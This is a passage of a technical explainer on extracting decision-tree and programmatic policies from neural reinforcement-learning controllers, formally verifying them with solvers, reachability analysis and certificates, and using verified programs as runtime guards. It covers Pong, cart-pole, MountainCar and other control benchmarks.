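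A state machine with three memory states and ten observation codes was enough to play Pong perfectly. The machine is small enough to draw on a single page, but it still needs a neural encoder to translate every image into one of the ten codes. A theorem about the machine covers only what happens after that translation, so if the encoder picks the wrong code, the machine can take the wrong action without violating the theorem.

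### Rules for continuous actions

VIPER's weight compares a finite list of actions, and an ordinary tree splits on one feature at a time, which are both awkward for a robot whose controls vary continuously. Suppose a car should brake whenever its distance to an obstacle in metres is less than twice its speed in metres per second. The boundary between braking and not braking is a sloping line, which an ordinary tree has to approximate with a staircase. For speeds up to 20 m/s, staying within one metre of the line takes 20 steps and 79 nodes in all. An oblique tree, which can test a weighted sum of features, needs one test and two leaves.

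*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) builds such trees with a linear formula for each control in every leaf. The method runs the network, groups the visited states into clusters and samples new states around the cluster centres, so that frequently visited regions do not dominate the data. It then searches for oblique splits that let the linear formulas fit well, drops features that contribute little, and merges neighbouring leaves that can share a formula. A DAgger loop repeats the process with states reached by running the tree.

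On MountainCar, two rules together performed as well as the network. One sets the acceleration to 0.8x + 0.4, and the other to 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where x is the car's position and v its velocity, both rescaled. Three linear tests determine which rule applies.

ORCAID's rules performed at least as well as ordinary trees and two older rule-learning methods on eight of the nine control tasks. On the other, half-cheetah, one of the older methods had a slight lead that may be due to chance. ORCAID's rules were also usually the smallest. Training them on half-cheetah took about half an hour, compared with 15 seconds for an ordinary tree. The ordinary trees did not use VIPER's weights, so the results do not show how ORCAID compares with VIPER. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues have not yet tested the rules on people, so the claim that people can understand them better rests on the rules' size and on ratings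 by six language models.

### Cutting a tree down

Another way to get a small policy is to extract a large tree and prune it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. The conversion alone was already costly on the harder tasks:

| Task | Network's score | Tree's score before pruning |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
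| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On HalfCheetah, the tree lost 44 per cent of the reward. Bastani and colleagues' half-cheetah tree, which had nearly 4,900 leaves, lost only 4 per cent, but it imitated a network that scored less than half as much. The comparison suggests that the better a policy controls a complex body, the larger the tree needed to imitate it. On LunarLander, the tree beat the network it imitated, perhaps because a simpler policy avoided some of the network's recurring mistakes.

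Ringer and Tokic's own pruning method counts how often runs pass through each node and removes the least visited nodes in batches. After each removal, it runs the tree again. If the reward has fallen too far, the method restores the batch and tries removing half of it at a time. In one series, for LunarLander with continuous controls, the tree shrank from 1,024 leaves to 32 while the average reward fell from 236.5 to 206.4. At 126 leaves, the average was only 163.5. Rewards varied widely from run to run, with standard deviations of about 90 to 160, so part of this drop and recovery is probably noise.

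Ringer and Tokic also found that some rarely visited nodes are crucial for the reward, so their method tests each removal. The test will not reliably catch a node that matters only for safety. Suppose a branch is used once in 1,000 flights and prevents a crash that would lose 1,000 points. Removing it lowers the average reward by one point. If the reward per flight has a standard deviation of 100 points, measuring the average to within half a point takes about 40,000 flights, which is too many to run for each of the hundreds of trees a pruning method tests.

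With a complete model of the environment, a program can calculate the effect of each removal instead of estimating it from samples. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) does this without a neural network. The tool takes an MDP with known probabilities and finds an optimal strategy using a model checker, a program that computes exact values for quantities such as the probability of reaching a goal. It then looks for a small tree whose result from the starting state is within a tolerance ε of the best possible.

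Much of the reduction in size comes from leaving out states where the choice hardly matters. The tool ignores states that the strategy never reaches, states where every action is equally good, and states from which even the worst behaviour would lower the probability of success by less than ε. It also merges pairs of leaves, and after each merge the model checker confirms that the tree is still within the tolerance.

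In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting an obstacle, and each move has a 10 per cent chance of sending it south instead. The previous version of the tool represented the optimal strategy exactly with 33 nodes. Leaving out irrelevant states reduced this to 21. With a tolerance of 0.001, five nodes were enough to represent a strategy of going up to the edge of the map, then right, then down.

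With a tolerance of 0.01, the tool produced trees of at most 15 nodes on 30 of 38 benchmarks, most of which have between 40,000 and 500,000 states. These figures use the smallest tree from 12 configurations of the tool. On 18 benchmarks the tree had a single node, which reflects the benchmarks as much as the tool. In one of them, a protocol for passing tokens between processes, every possible strategy succeeds with certainty, so a single node is enough.

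When the goal is safety, the operator should set the tolerance well below the best strategy's own risk of crashing. If the best strategy crashes with a probability of 0.1 per cent, a tolerance of 0.01 allows a tree that crashes with a probability of 1.1 per cent, which is 11 times as high.

There is little reason to extract a tree from a network when a model is available and small enough to solve exactly. Extraction is useful when the model has continuous variables or too many states to solve but a verification tool can still check one simple policy against it.

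### Where extraction fails

None of these methods yields a readable tree that works directly on images. Each split compares one input with a threshold, and a single pixel means very little. To find a one-pixel ball on a 100-by-100-pixel screen, a tree may have to test nearly all 10,000 positions. Given the coordinates of the ball and the paddle, it can test where the ball is in a single step. Bastani and colleagues therefore gave their Pong tree symbolic features, and Verma and colleagues tested only environments with symbolic inputs. In a real system, another component, usually a neural network, has to compute these features from camera images, and a proof about the tree assumes that this component is correct.

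Even with good features, some policies are too complex for a small tree. Half-cheetah has 17 state variables and six controls, and the published trees for it are either huge or much worse than the network. Linear formulas in the leaves help where behaviour changes smoothly, but less where a policy consists of many special cases, as the final point in Pong suggests.

Rare critical states are a more serious problem for safety, because VIPER can give extra weight only to states it has recorded. The Pong tree was based on 800 runs. If a dangerous situation arises independently in one run out of 1,000, there is a 45 per cent chance that none of the 800 runs includes it. The tree's action then depends on whichever leaf that situation falls into. A designer who knows about the danger can start some of the runs there deliberately, but this does not help with dangers that nobody has thought of.

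The usual measures of success do not reveal such gaps. A tree that disagrees with its oracle on only 0.1 per cent of steps may still cause a crash if one of those steps is beside a building. A tree that disagrees on 5 per cent of steps, all in open air, is safer. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues observed that a lower imitation error does not necessarily bring a higher reward, because small deviations can add up over a run.

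Even a perfect imitation score would not show that the extracted policy is safe, because a faithful copy reproduces the oracle's faults. If the oracle takes a shortcut that ends in a crash once in 1,000 flights, so does the copy. VIPER's weights come from the same reward as the oracle, so if that reward penalizes crashes too lightly, the weights will be too low for the states where crashes happen.

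Bastani and colleagues found a gap of this kind in one of their trees. The tree had 31 nodes and played a toy version of Pong perfectly in tests, but they used a verification tool to show that it could miss the ball when the ball started near the edge of the screen.

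## Proving properties of an extracted policy

Bastani and colleagues ran their 31-node tree for toy Pong 50 times, and it never lost. They then expressed the tree, the game and the property as one logical formula and gave it to Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying such a formula. Z3 found a losing game in under five seconds.

### Turning toy Pong into a formula

The game has a single paddle at the bottom of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high. The ball bounces off the other three sides without losing speed. A state consists of five numbers: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The player loses if the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle.

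The tree's tests and the ball's bounces divide the states into regions S₁ to S_k. Within one region, the tree always picks the same action and the ball always moves in the same way, so the next state is a linear function βᵢ · s of the current one. One step of the game then becomes the formula

φₜ = (sₜ₋₁ ∈ S₁ ⇒ sₜ = β₁ · sₜ₋₁) ∧ … ∧ (sₜ₋₁ ∈ S_k ⇒ sₜ = β_k · sₜ₋₁).

The published paper joins these conditions with "or" instead of "and". A reviewer for NIPS (2018), where the paper appeared, noticed that this would make the formula always true. In the water tank example, suppose consumers always draw one litre per step and the policy opens the inlet below three litres. The two conditions are "if the level is below three, it stays the same" and "if the level is three or more, it falls by one". At five litres, the first condition is true because its "if" part is false, so joining the two with "or"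 allows any next level, including zero. A solver using such a formula would keep finding impossible counterexamples and could never prove a tree correct. Since Bastani and colleagues did eventually obtain a proof, the mistake is probably only in the printed text.

The property also has to fit into a finite formula, although the tree should never lose in a game of any length. Bastani and colleagues use the upper half of the screen, Y₀, much as the proof for the water tank used levels of two litres or more. They assume that the ball's vertical speed is always at least 1, so it needs at most 40 steps to cross the screen and come back. If every ball that starts in the upper half is there again within 40 steps, the same argument applies from that point on, and the player never loses. The formula for this is

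ψ = (φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φ₄₀ ∧ s₀ ∈ Y₀) ⇒ (s₁ ∈ Y₀ ∨ … ∨ s₄₀ ∈ Y₀).

The solver receives the negation of ψ, which describes a game that follows the rules, starts in the upper half and does not return there within 40 steps. Any solution is a losing game that people can replay. If there is no solution, the tree is correct for all of the infinitely many starting states in Y₀.

A tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves, so there are up to 16⁴⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, sequences of leaves that a game could pass through in 40 steps. When the solver finds that a few of the inequalities contradict each other, it rules out every sequence that contains those inequalities, so it does not have to try the sequences one by one.

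### The missed ball and the two repairs

In the losing game, the paddle moves back and forth and misses the ball. Bastani and colleagues examined this case by hand and found two ways to fix it.

In one part of the state space, the tree chose a clearly bad action. One fix was to add a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action there. Another was to lengthen the paddle from eight units to nine. With either fix, Z3 found no further counterexample, which proves that the player never loses.

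Another NIPS reviewer asked why anyone would change the paddle instead of the policy. In a computer game, a longer paddle just makes the task easier. In a physical system, the equivalent would be a hardware change, such as stronger brakes, which is sometimes a reasonable response to a failed proof. The extra test shows an advantage of trees more clearly, because an engineer can correct one region of a tree without changing the rest of the policy, whereas changing a few weights in a network usually affects its actions in many other states.

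### Why the proof does not extend to the network

The solver found a game that the tree loses but the original network does not, so the fault arose during extraction. Bastani and colleagues add that they have no way of knowing whether the network loses in some other situation.

Therefore, neither safety nor faults necessarily carry over from one policy to the other, and a counterexample for the tree does not show that the network is unsafe. An operator who proves the tree correct but deploys the network, perhaps because it performs better, has no guarantee that the network is safe.

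The proof would carry over if the two policies chose the same action in every state the system can reach. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) achieves this by converting a network into a tree that computes the same function. Common types of network can be converted this way because they are piecewise linear, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A tree that exactly matches a large network may therefore be as hard to verify as the network.

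### Ten steps of cart-pole

For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues trained a network to keep the pole upright while moving the cart to the right, and extracted a tree from it. They wanted to prove that the pole never tilts beyond a given angle, but they had to simplify the problem in two ways:

- They checked only the first ten steps. In the usual simulation, a step lasts 0.02 seconds, so the proof covers a fifth of a second.
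- They replaced the equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is accurate while the pole is nearly upright.

Z3 proved the simplified property in 1.5 seconds for all starting states with each of the four state variables between −0.05 and 0.05. Since the approximation has no error bound, the result is not a proof about the original equations, even for ten steps. Bastani and colleagues suggest that future work enclose the true motion between upper and lower linear bounds.

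The short horizon was the greater weakness. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) extracted 21 new trees for the standard cart-pole task with VIPER and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. For 20 of them, it found starting states from which the pole fell or the cart left the track within that time.

The three best trees scored at least 490 out of 500 on average, and all three passed a check over ten steps. One of them failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test with 1,000 episodes would have about one chance in 8,300 of finding such a failure. The 2018 proof covered a different tree, so these failures do not contradict it, but they show that a ten-step proof does not rule out failure in the next 190 steps.

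### Following sets of states through a tree

Bastani and colleagues put all the steps into one formula, which grows with every step. The alternative is to compute the set of states the system can reach after each step or every few steps. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* describes this as often more tractable because it breaks the problem into smaller ones, but errors in the computed sets can build up.

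König and colleagues use the second method. For cart-pole, they proceed as follows:

1. Start with a box that contains all starting states.
2. Cut the box along the tree's tests, so that the tree picks a single action in each piece.
3. Move each piece forward by one step and enclose the result in a new box.
4. Discard any box that lies inside another with the same action.
5. Stop if a box extends beyond the safe states. Otherwise, repeat from step 2.

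A tree makes verification easier because each test compares one variable with a threshold, so the cuts are exact. The boxes enclose every reachable state but also include unreachable ones, as do the shapes that some safety filters use. A verdict of "safe" is therefore a proof, while "unsafe" may be a false alarm. For cart-pole, the boxes were typically at most 0.02 per cent too wide after one step, but a box that slightly overlaps a neighbouring region produces an additional piece with a different action.

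These boxes eventually exhaust the computer's memory. If every box split into two at each step, there would be about 1,000 boxes after ten steps and a billion after 30. Growth is slower in practice, but it still prevented any complete 200-step proof for cart-pole, which has only four state variables.

A check after each step can also miss a violation between steps. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina, Demirović and Larsen, 2023) addresses this. König and colleagues describe its method as propagating sets of reachable states through tree policies in continuous time. Such a method has to enclose every state the system could pass through between decisions. König and colleagues do not need this, because they treat the simulator's discrete steps as the true system.

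### Repairing a tree automatically

A failed proof can guide further training. König and colleagues trace each violating box back to earlier states and start half of the new training episodes there, with the rest starting in the usual places. The program then verifies the new tree and repeats the process. The trees in this experiment were trained directly by reinforcement learning rather than extracted from a network, which shows that a verifiable tree does not always require an oracle.

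To find out whether the counterexamples help, König and colleagues ran the same procedure with ordinary starting states only:

| Result | Before | With counterexamples | With ordinary starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: average number of steps proved | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: average score out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCar: runs with a complete proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
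| MountainCar: average score | 84 | 92 | 92 |

For MountainCar, a complete proof shows that the car reaches the top of the hill within 200 steps from every permitted starting position. The counterexamples made the procedure faster and somewhat more successful, but most of the improvement also occurred without them, through further training and keeping a new tree only if it verified at least as well as the previous one.

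On cart-pole, the longer proofs came with a lower score. König and colleagues think this is because the additional training episodes ended after 200 steps, while the score counts up to 500. The additional training therefore did not favor keeping the tree's pole in a good position for the remaining 300 steps.

### Proving that the pole settles

Keeping the pole from falling is a weaker requirement than bringing it to rest. A controller is stable around a goal state if every run that starts close enough to the goal converges to it. The set of starting states from which runs converge to the goal is called the region of attraction.

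The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which behaves like the energy of a system with friction. It is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else in the region, and decreases along every run. Suppose an error x changes at the rate −x + x³. Then V = x² changes at the rate −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative whenever x lies between −1 and 1, except at zero. Every error with magnitude below 1 therefore shrinks to zero. A linear approximation keeps only −x, which wrongly implies that larger errors shrink to zero as well.

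For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues looked for a function of the form V(s) = sᵀPs, where P is a matrix of numbers. They first chose P so that V decreases under the linear approximation. Then they used a more accurate approximation f, a polynomial of degree five, and searched for the largest ρ for which some function λ(s) ≥ 0 satisfies

λ(s) · sᵀPf(s) + (ρ − V(s)) · ‖s‖² ≤ 0 for all s.

Where V(s) is below ρ, the second term is positive except at the goal, so the first term must be negative and V must be decreasing. A run that starts with V below ρ can therefore never leave this region. Sum-of-squares optimisation checks the condition for all states at once by writing the polynomials involved as sums of squares, which can never be negative.

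The computation took 3.9 seconds and gave ρ = 3.75. The resulting region includes all states in which each variable is within 0.03 of zero, so the pole can start up to about 1.7 degrees from upright. A method that checks small cells of the state space one at a time ran for more than ten minutes and covered 10⁻¹⁵ of that volume.

The tree has a different linear formula in each leaf, and the function V applies only to the leaf that contains the goal. Bastani and colleagues take the part of the region that lies in this leaf as the tree's region of attraction. The argument has a gap here, because a run can start inside the leaf and move out of it before settling, and a different formula then takes over. Reducing ρ until the whole region fits inside the leaf would close this gap.

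Bastani and colleagues first extracted a tree from a network trained on reward in the usual way. Both got the maximum reward, but neither was stable, because the reward required only that the pole stay above a certain height, and a pole that sways forever meets this requirement. They therefore extracted the stable tree from a different oracle, iLQR, a planning method from control theory that is stable near the goal by design but needs a model of the system. This tree had three nodes and also got the maximum reward.

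### How far a state can move before the action changes

Bastani and colleagues had no equations of motion for the Atari version of Pong, so they checked robustness instead, which requires only the policy. A policy is ε-robust in state s₀ if it picks the same action in every state whose features all lie within ε of those of s₀.

A tree's robustness is easy to compute exactly. For each leaf with a different action, the program finds the nearest state that ends up in that leaf by solving a linear program:

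minimise ε, subject to

- the state s passes every test on the path to the leaf
- |sᵢ − (s₀)ᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i.

The printed version has "maximise", which would not give the nearest state. The robustness of s₀ is the smallest result over all these leaves. Suppose a car is six metres from an obstacle and moving at 4 m/s, and the tree's action is to continue. One braking leaf covers distances below five metres and speeds above 3 m/s, so the distance has to fall by one metre to reach it. Another covers distances below eight metres and speeds above 4.5 m/s, so the speed has to rise by 0.5 m/s. If there are no other braking leaves, the robustness is 0.5.

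Bastani and colleagues computed this for five random states of their 769-node Pong tree and compared it with Reluplex, a leading network verifier at the time:

| | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Time per state | under 3 seconds | 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and one timeout after an hour |
| Precision of the result | 0.00001 | 0.1 |

The network in this comparison was separate from the oracle and trained on the same seven features as the tree. Five states are also a small sample, though the difference in speed is large.

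A robust policy can still choose wrong actions. For example, a tree that always moves the paddle left is perfectly robust but loses every game. Robustness is useful against small measurement errors only if the action in the original state is a good one.

### Model checking with probabilities

None of the proofs so far involves chance. If the environment is an MDP with finitely many states and known probabilities, a model checker can compute how likely a given policy is to meet a requirement. Once the policy is fixed, there are no choices left to make, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which each state simply has a probability for each next state. The probability x(s) of reaching a goal from state s satisfies

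x(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · x(s′),

with x(s) = 1 in goal states and 0 in states from which the policy can no longer reach the goal. This is simpler than the calculation for a shield, which also has to find the best action in each state.

COOL-MC, a tool that connects learned policies with the model checker Storm, builds this chain from the starting state. It queries the policy for an action in each state, adds the possible next states, and continues until it finds no new ones. It uses only the policy's outputs, so it can check a network as easily as a tree. If the MDP is small enough for this method, extraction doesn't make verification easier.

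Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, used the tool on networks with an unusual origin. A large language model read a description of each task and wrote the network's weights directly, without any training. In one task, a taxi has to complete two jobs and, until then, must never carry a passenger with fewer than four units of fuel. In the notation of temporal logic, the requirement is

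P≥1(¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2),

where U means "until" and P≥1 means "with probability 1".

In one run, the first network met this requirement although it picked an optimal action in only 37.9 per cent of the states. The language model then used a list of optimal actions to correct the network, which raised this share to 98.4 per cent, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1 to 0. The first network's mistakes had all been in states that the taxi never reached or where they did no harm, whereas the corrected network made a mistake that stopped the taxi from meeting the requirement. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the probability was 1 again.

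Gross also took six networks that completed two jobs with certainty and checked whether they would complete a third. Four completed it with certainty and two never did. The proof for two jobs could not show this difference, because runs in that model end when the second job is done.

These results are exact up to small numerical errors, but the largest model had only 16,496 states, and the networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The method has to visit every reachable state, so it does not apply directly to continuous systems such as cart-pole.

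### Verifying the network itself

When Bastani and colleagues published VIPER, the slow results from Reluplex were a strong argument for replacing networks with trees. Network verifiers have improved a great deal since then, and researchers compare them every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists results for 13 tools.

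The best tools enclose each neuron's output between linear bounds. A common type of neuron outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. If z lies between −1 and 3, the output lies between 0 and 0.75(z + 1). Passing such bounds through the network gives limits on its final outputs. If these limits are too loose to prove the property, the tool splits the problem into two cases for a neuron, z < 0 and z ≥ 0. The neuron is linear in each case, so the bounds become tighter. Graphics processors can work on many cases at once.

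The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. One set of problems concerns ACAS Xu, 45 networks of 300 neurons each that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. In 2017, some of these checks took days or did not finish, but the competition now allows 116 seconds for each. Another set uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

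Size alone therefore no longer rules out verification, but some problems are still too hard. For six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN could not resolve 2,994 of 60,000 problems within the limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. Most of the competition's problems also concern a single output of the network, such as the label of a slightly altered image, rather than a sequence of decisions.

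Neural-network verifiers can also give wrong answers. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave an incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. The winner did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every tool to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Verifiers for trees can also have bugs, but they do less computation.

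### Certificates for runs of any length

A certificate is a function that extends these tools to whole runs by reducing safety over unlimited time to a condition on single steps, as the inductive invariant did for the water tank. A second network can learn this function. Its training does not have to be reliable, because the verifier checks the certificate and rejects a bad one.

A barrier certificate is a function h that is at least zero in every starting state. The verifier has to show that the states where h(s) ≥ 0 form an inductive invariant, meaning that none of them is unsafe and the policy never leads out of them. To check this with a standard tool, researchers combine the policy, the model of the environment and the certificate into one large network that takes the state as input. The tool then has to analyse only a single pass through this network to check whether the policy can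 lead out of the invariant. VNN-COMP includes nine control tasks of this kind, called cersyve, with two to six state variables.

A neural Lyapunov function works the same way, except that it must decrease at every step. One set of competition problems requires such a proof for a neural controller that stabilises a drone in a vertical plane. This is a clear advance, since in 2018 Bastani and colleagues knew of no way to prove a neural policy stable other than checking the state space cell by cell. However, in these problems a trained network approximates the drone's real equations of motion. The proof applies to this approximation, which leaves the same kind of gap as the linear model of cart-pole.

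If the environment involves chance, a supermartingale certificate can bound the probability of failure. This is a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average does not increase from one step to the next:

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · B(s′) ≤ B(s).

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s is then at most B(s), because the average value of B over all runs never rises above its starting value, and every run that becomes unsafe counts for at least 1 in that average.

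The drone from the city map steers north past a building, and on each move a gust blows it into the wall with a probability of 5 per cent. Let B be 0.1 in cell 4B, 0.05 in 4C, 0 in 4D and beyond, and 1 in the building. From 4B, the average value of B after one move is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975, which is below 0.1, and the condition also holds in the other cells. The probability of a crash from 4B is therefore at most 10 per cent, and the true value is 9.75 per cent. The violation budgets in the probabilistic shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues obey the same conditions, but the agent declares those budgets as it goes along, whereas B has to be found in advance and work for every state. With continuous states, the sum becomes an integral, which the verifier has to bound over whole regions.

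### Whether extraction still makes proofs easier

Certificates weaken the case for extraction because they allow proofs about the trained network itself. The designer avoids the new faults that extraction can introduce and the large loss of reward seen on tasks such as half-cheetah. But someone has to find a certificate, which may require retraining the network, and the systems certified so far have few state variables.

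Trees still have some of their advantages. Their regions have exact boundaries, a standard solver can handle small trees in seconds, and an engineer can repair a single branch by hand. This is most useful for small controllers with a few meaningful inputs. The Pong proof worked well because the game is piecewise linear and a simple argument covers games of any length. In cart-pole, the motion is nonlinear, and König and colleagues' proofs ran out of memory even though the policy was already a tree. Simplifying the policy removes only one source of difficulty, which may not be the largest over long horizons.

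The two approaches can also be combined, because a certificate works for a tree as well as for a network. The published results make it hard to judge which is easier in practice. The 2018 comparison used a network verifier that is now obsolete, VNN-COMP does not include trees, and König and colleagues did not verify the networks from which they extracted their trees.

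## Using an extracted program to guard the neural policy

A proof about an extracted program does not cover the network it imitates, and the program usually earns less reward than the network. Running the two together can address both problems. The network chooses the actions, and the program takes over only when the network's next action could lead out of a set of states where the program is provably safe. This is the Simplex design with an extracted program as the backup controller.

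### Why the combined system is safe

Let f be the network, g the program and φ an inductive invariant of the program. Let N(s, a) be the set of all next states that the model allows after action a in state s. The guarded policy h is

h(s) = f(s) if N(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and h(s) = g(s) otherwise.

As in any Simplex design, the system stays in φ whatever the network proposes, because the check blocks any network action that would leave φ and the invariant guarantees that the program's actions stay within it. A network that seldom approaches the edge of φ keeps nearly all of its performance.

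In the water tank example, the program opens the inlet below three litres, and the levels of two litres or more form an invariant. Suppose the network would close the inlet at 2.5 litres. The level could then fall to 1.5, outside the invariant, so the program takes over and opens the inlet. This intervention is unnecessary, because opening the inlet at 1.5 litres would still keep the level above the limit of one. The levels of one litre or more are also an invariant of the program, and a guard that used this larger set would have let the network close the inlet.

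The program's abilities also limit the guard. If a car's program brakes at only 2 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop from 10 m/s, so the guard has to intervene at least that far from a wall, even if full braking would stop the car in 10 metres. Heck and colleagues describe classical shields as independent of any policy, which lets them leave every safe policy alone. A guard built from one program lacks this independence, but its designer does not have to compute the whole safe region.

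### Finding a program together with its invariant

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, built such guards for systems with continuous states and actions. The designer supplies equations of motion, the starting states, the unsafe states and a template for the program. For a pendulum that has to stay upright, the template is

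action = θ₁ · angle + θ₂ · angular velocity.

The method then searches for the numbers θ and an invariant:

1. **Imitate the network.** The search starts with θ at zero. It shifts θ slightly in a random direction and in the opposite one, runs both programs, and compares their actions with the network's in the states they visit. Unsafe states incur a large penalty. It then moves θ towards the better program and repeats.
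2. **Look for an invariant.** A solver searches for a polynomial E that is positive in every unsafe state, at most zero in every starting state, and never increases from one step to the next. The states where E is at most zero then form an inductive invariant.
3. **Shrink the task if the solver fails.** The method keeps only the starting states near a chosen one, halving the radius each time, and returns to step 1.
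4. **Cover the remaining states.** Once the solver succeeds, the method looks for a starting state outside all the invariants found so far. This state is the counterexample, and the method fits another program around it.

The method stops when the invariants together cover every starting state. The resulting program has one branch for each invariant, and each branch uses the formula paired with that invariant. A counterexample here is only a state without a proof, since the solver may fail to find one even if the program is safe. The solver must also show that E does not increase anywhere, even deep inside the safe states, which is a stricter condition than an invariant needs. This condition makes the search much easier, but it can rule out valid invariants.

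Zhu and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with an oscillator whose position x starts between −2.5 and 2.5 and whose velocity y starts between −2 and 2. Both must stay between −5 and 5. The method first found the program 0.39x − 1.41y, but its invariant left out some starting states, including x = 2.249, y = 2. A second program, 0.88x − 2.34y, has an invariant that contains this state. Neither invariant covers all the starting states, but the two together do.

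The network is useful even for finding such simple programs. Zhu and colleagues tried to train a linear controller directly for a pendulum with a tight limit on the control action, but neither reinforcement learning nor random search found one that worked. The search quickly found one when it had a trained network to imitate.

### Results on 15 control tasks

Zhu and colleagues simulated each of 15 tasks 1,000 times, with 5,000 steps per run. In seven tasks, the network never failed and the guard never intervened. In the other eight, the network alone failed between 8 and 371 times, and the guard prevented every failure. The table shows five of these eight:

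| Task | Variables | Failures without guard | Interventions in 5 million steps | Extra running time | Steps to settle, guarded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
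| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

On all 15 tasks, the system took longer to reach a steady state when the program replaced the network than when the program guarded it.

In the platoon, the guard often intervened several times in a row, because the network proposed another unsafe action immediately after each correction. In the oscillator task, 74 per cent of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision and the rest were unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues attribute the unnecessary ones to the penalty for unsafe states, which made the program more cautious and less like the network.

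A designer can also replace the guard without retraining the network. When Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, a network trained on the lighter one failed 77 times in 1,000 runs. Finding a new program and invariant took 581 seconds, while training a network of that size takes at least 1,500 seconds, and the new guard prevented the failures. When they added an obstacle to the self-driving task, the new guard kept the car from hitting it but intervened 108,320 times, on about 2 per cent of steps.

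### Rebuilding the guard during training

Zhu and colleagues' guard comes too late for training, and a guard built beforehand may hold the agent back, because its program was written before anyone knew what good behaviour looked like. REVEL, which Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, introduced, avoids both problems by updating the guard as the network improves. It extends PROPEL's alternation between networks and programs with a safety proof in every round. The designer supplies a first program that is safe but may perform poorly, and REVEL repeats three steps:

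1. **Lift.** Train a network to imitate the current program, and let it act under that program's guard.
2. **Update.** Improve the network by gradient steps. The program and its invariant stay fixed, so every intermediate policy is safe.
3. **Project.** Fit a new program to the guarded network and compute a new invariant.

Each program divides the state space into regions and uses a linear formula in each one. To keep a formula safe while fitting it, REVEL draws a box around its current coefficients and proves that every formula with coefficients in that box is safe. It then takes a gradient step towards the network's behaviour, moves back to the box if the step went outside, and draws a new box. This way, it only has to verify formulas close to the ones it passes through. REVEL can also split a region in two and fit a separate formula to each part.

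Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten tasks, rebuilding the guard five times during training. They compared it with DDPG, a standard learning algorithm that received a penalty for violations, and with CPO, an algorithm for constrained learning. DDPG and CPO each violated the safety property in eight of the ten tasks. On the pendulum, CPO violated it an average of 9,906 times per training run. REVEL performed as well as or better than DDPG on seven tasks, better than CPO on four, and slightly worse than CPO on two.

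Updating the guard let REVEL outperform a fixed guard on four of the ten tasks, by a wide margin on two. In an obstacle task, the robot with the fixed guard made a sharp bend where the guard intervened, while REVEL's robot took a smooth path around the obstacle. But building guards took a lot of computing time, averaging 87 per cent of the total on eight tasks. On one, it took about seven hours, compared with 16 minutes for training the network.

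Anderson and colleagues also bound how much worse the programs are, on average over T rounds, than the best program of the same form:

average cost − best cost = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ).

Here σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, ε the error in fitting each new program, and β the bias from sampling. L measures how sharply the gradient of the cost can change, and ζ is an upper limit on the probability that the program overrides the network. The last term appears because the network learns nothing from steps where the program acts. More training removes only the 1/T part, so a bad fit or frequent interventions can leave a permanent loss.

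The printed proof introduces a constant error, caused by the correlation between interventions and gradients, but omits it from the result. This gap seems repairable, because the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability at most ζ is also at most ζ, which makes the missing error proportional to √ζ. If interventions occur on 1 per cent of steps, √ζ is 0.1, ten times as large as ζ. The theorem also assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which is doubtful for neural networks. The safety proof does not depend on this bound, which concerns only performance.

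In their experiments, Anderson and colleagues proved safety only for a fixed number of steps, although the general method allows for invariants that cover runs of any length.

### Running the shield only where the network lacks a proof

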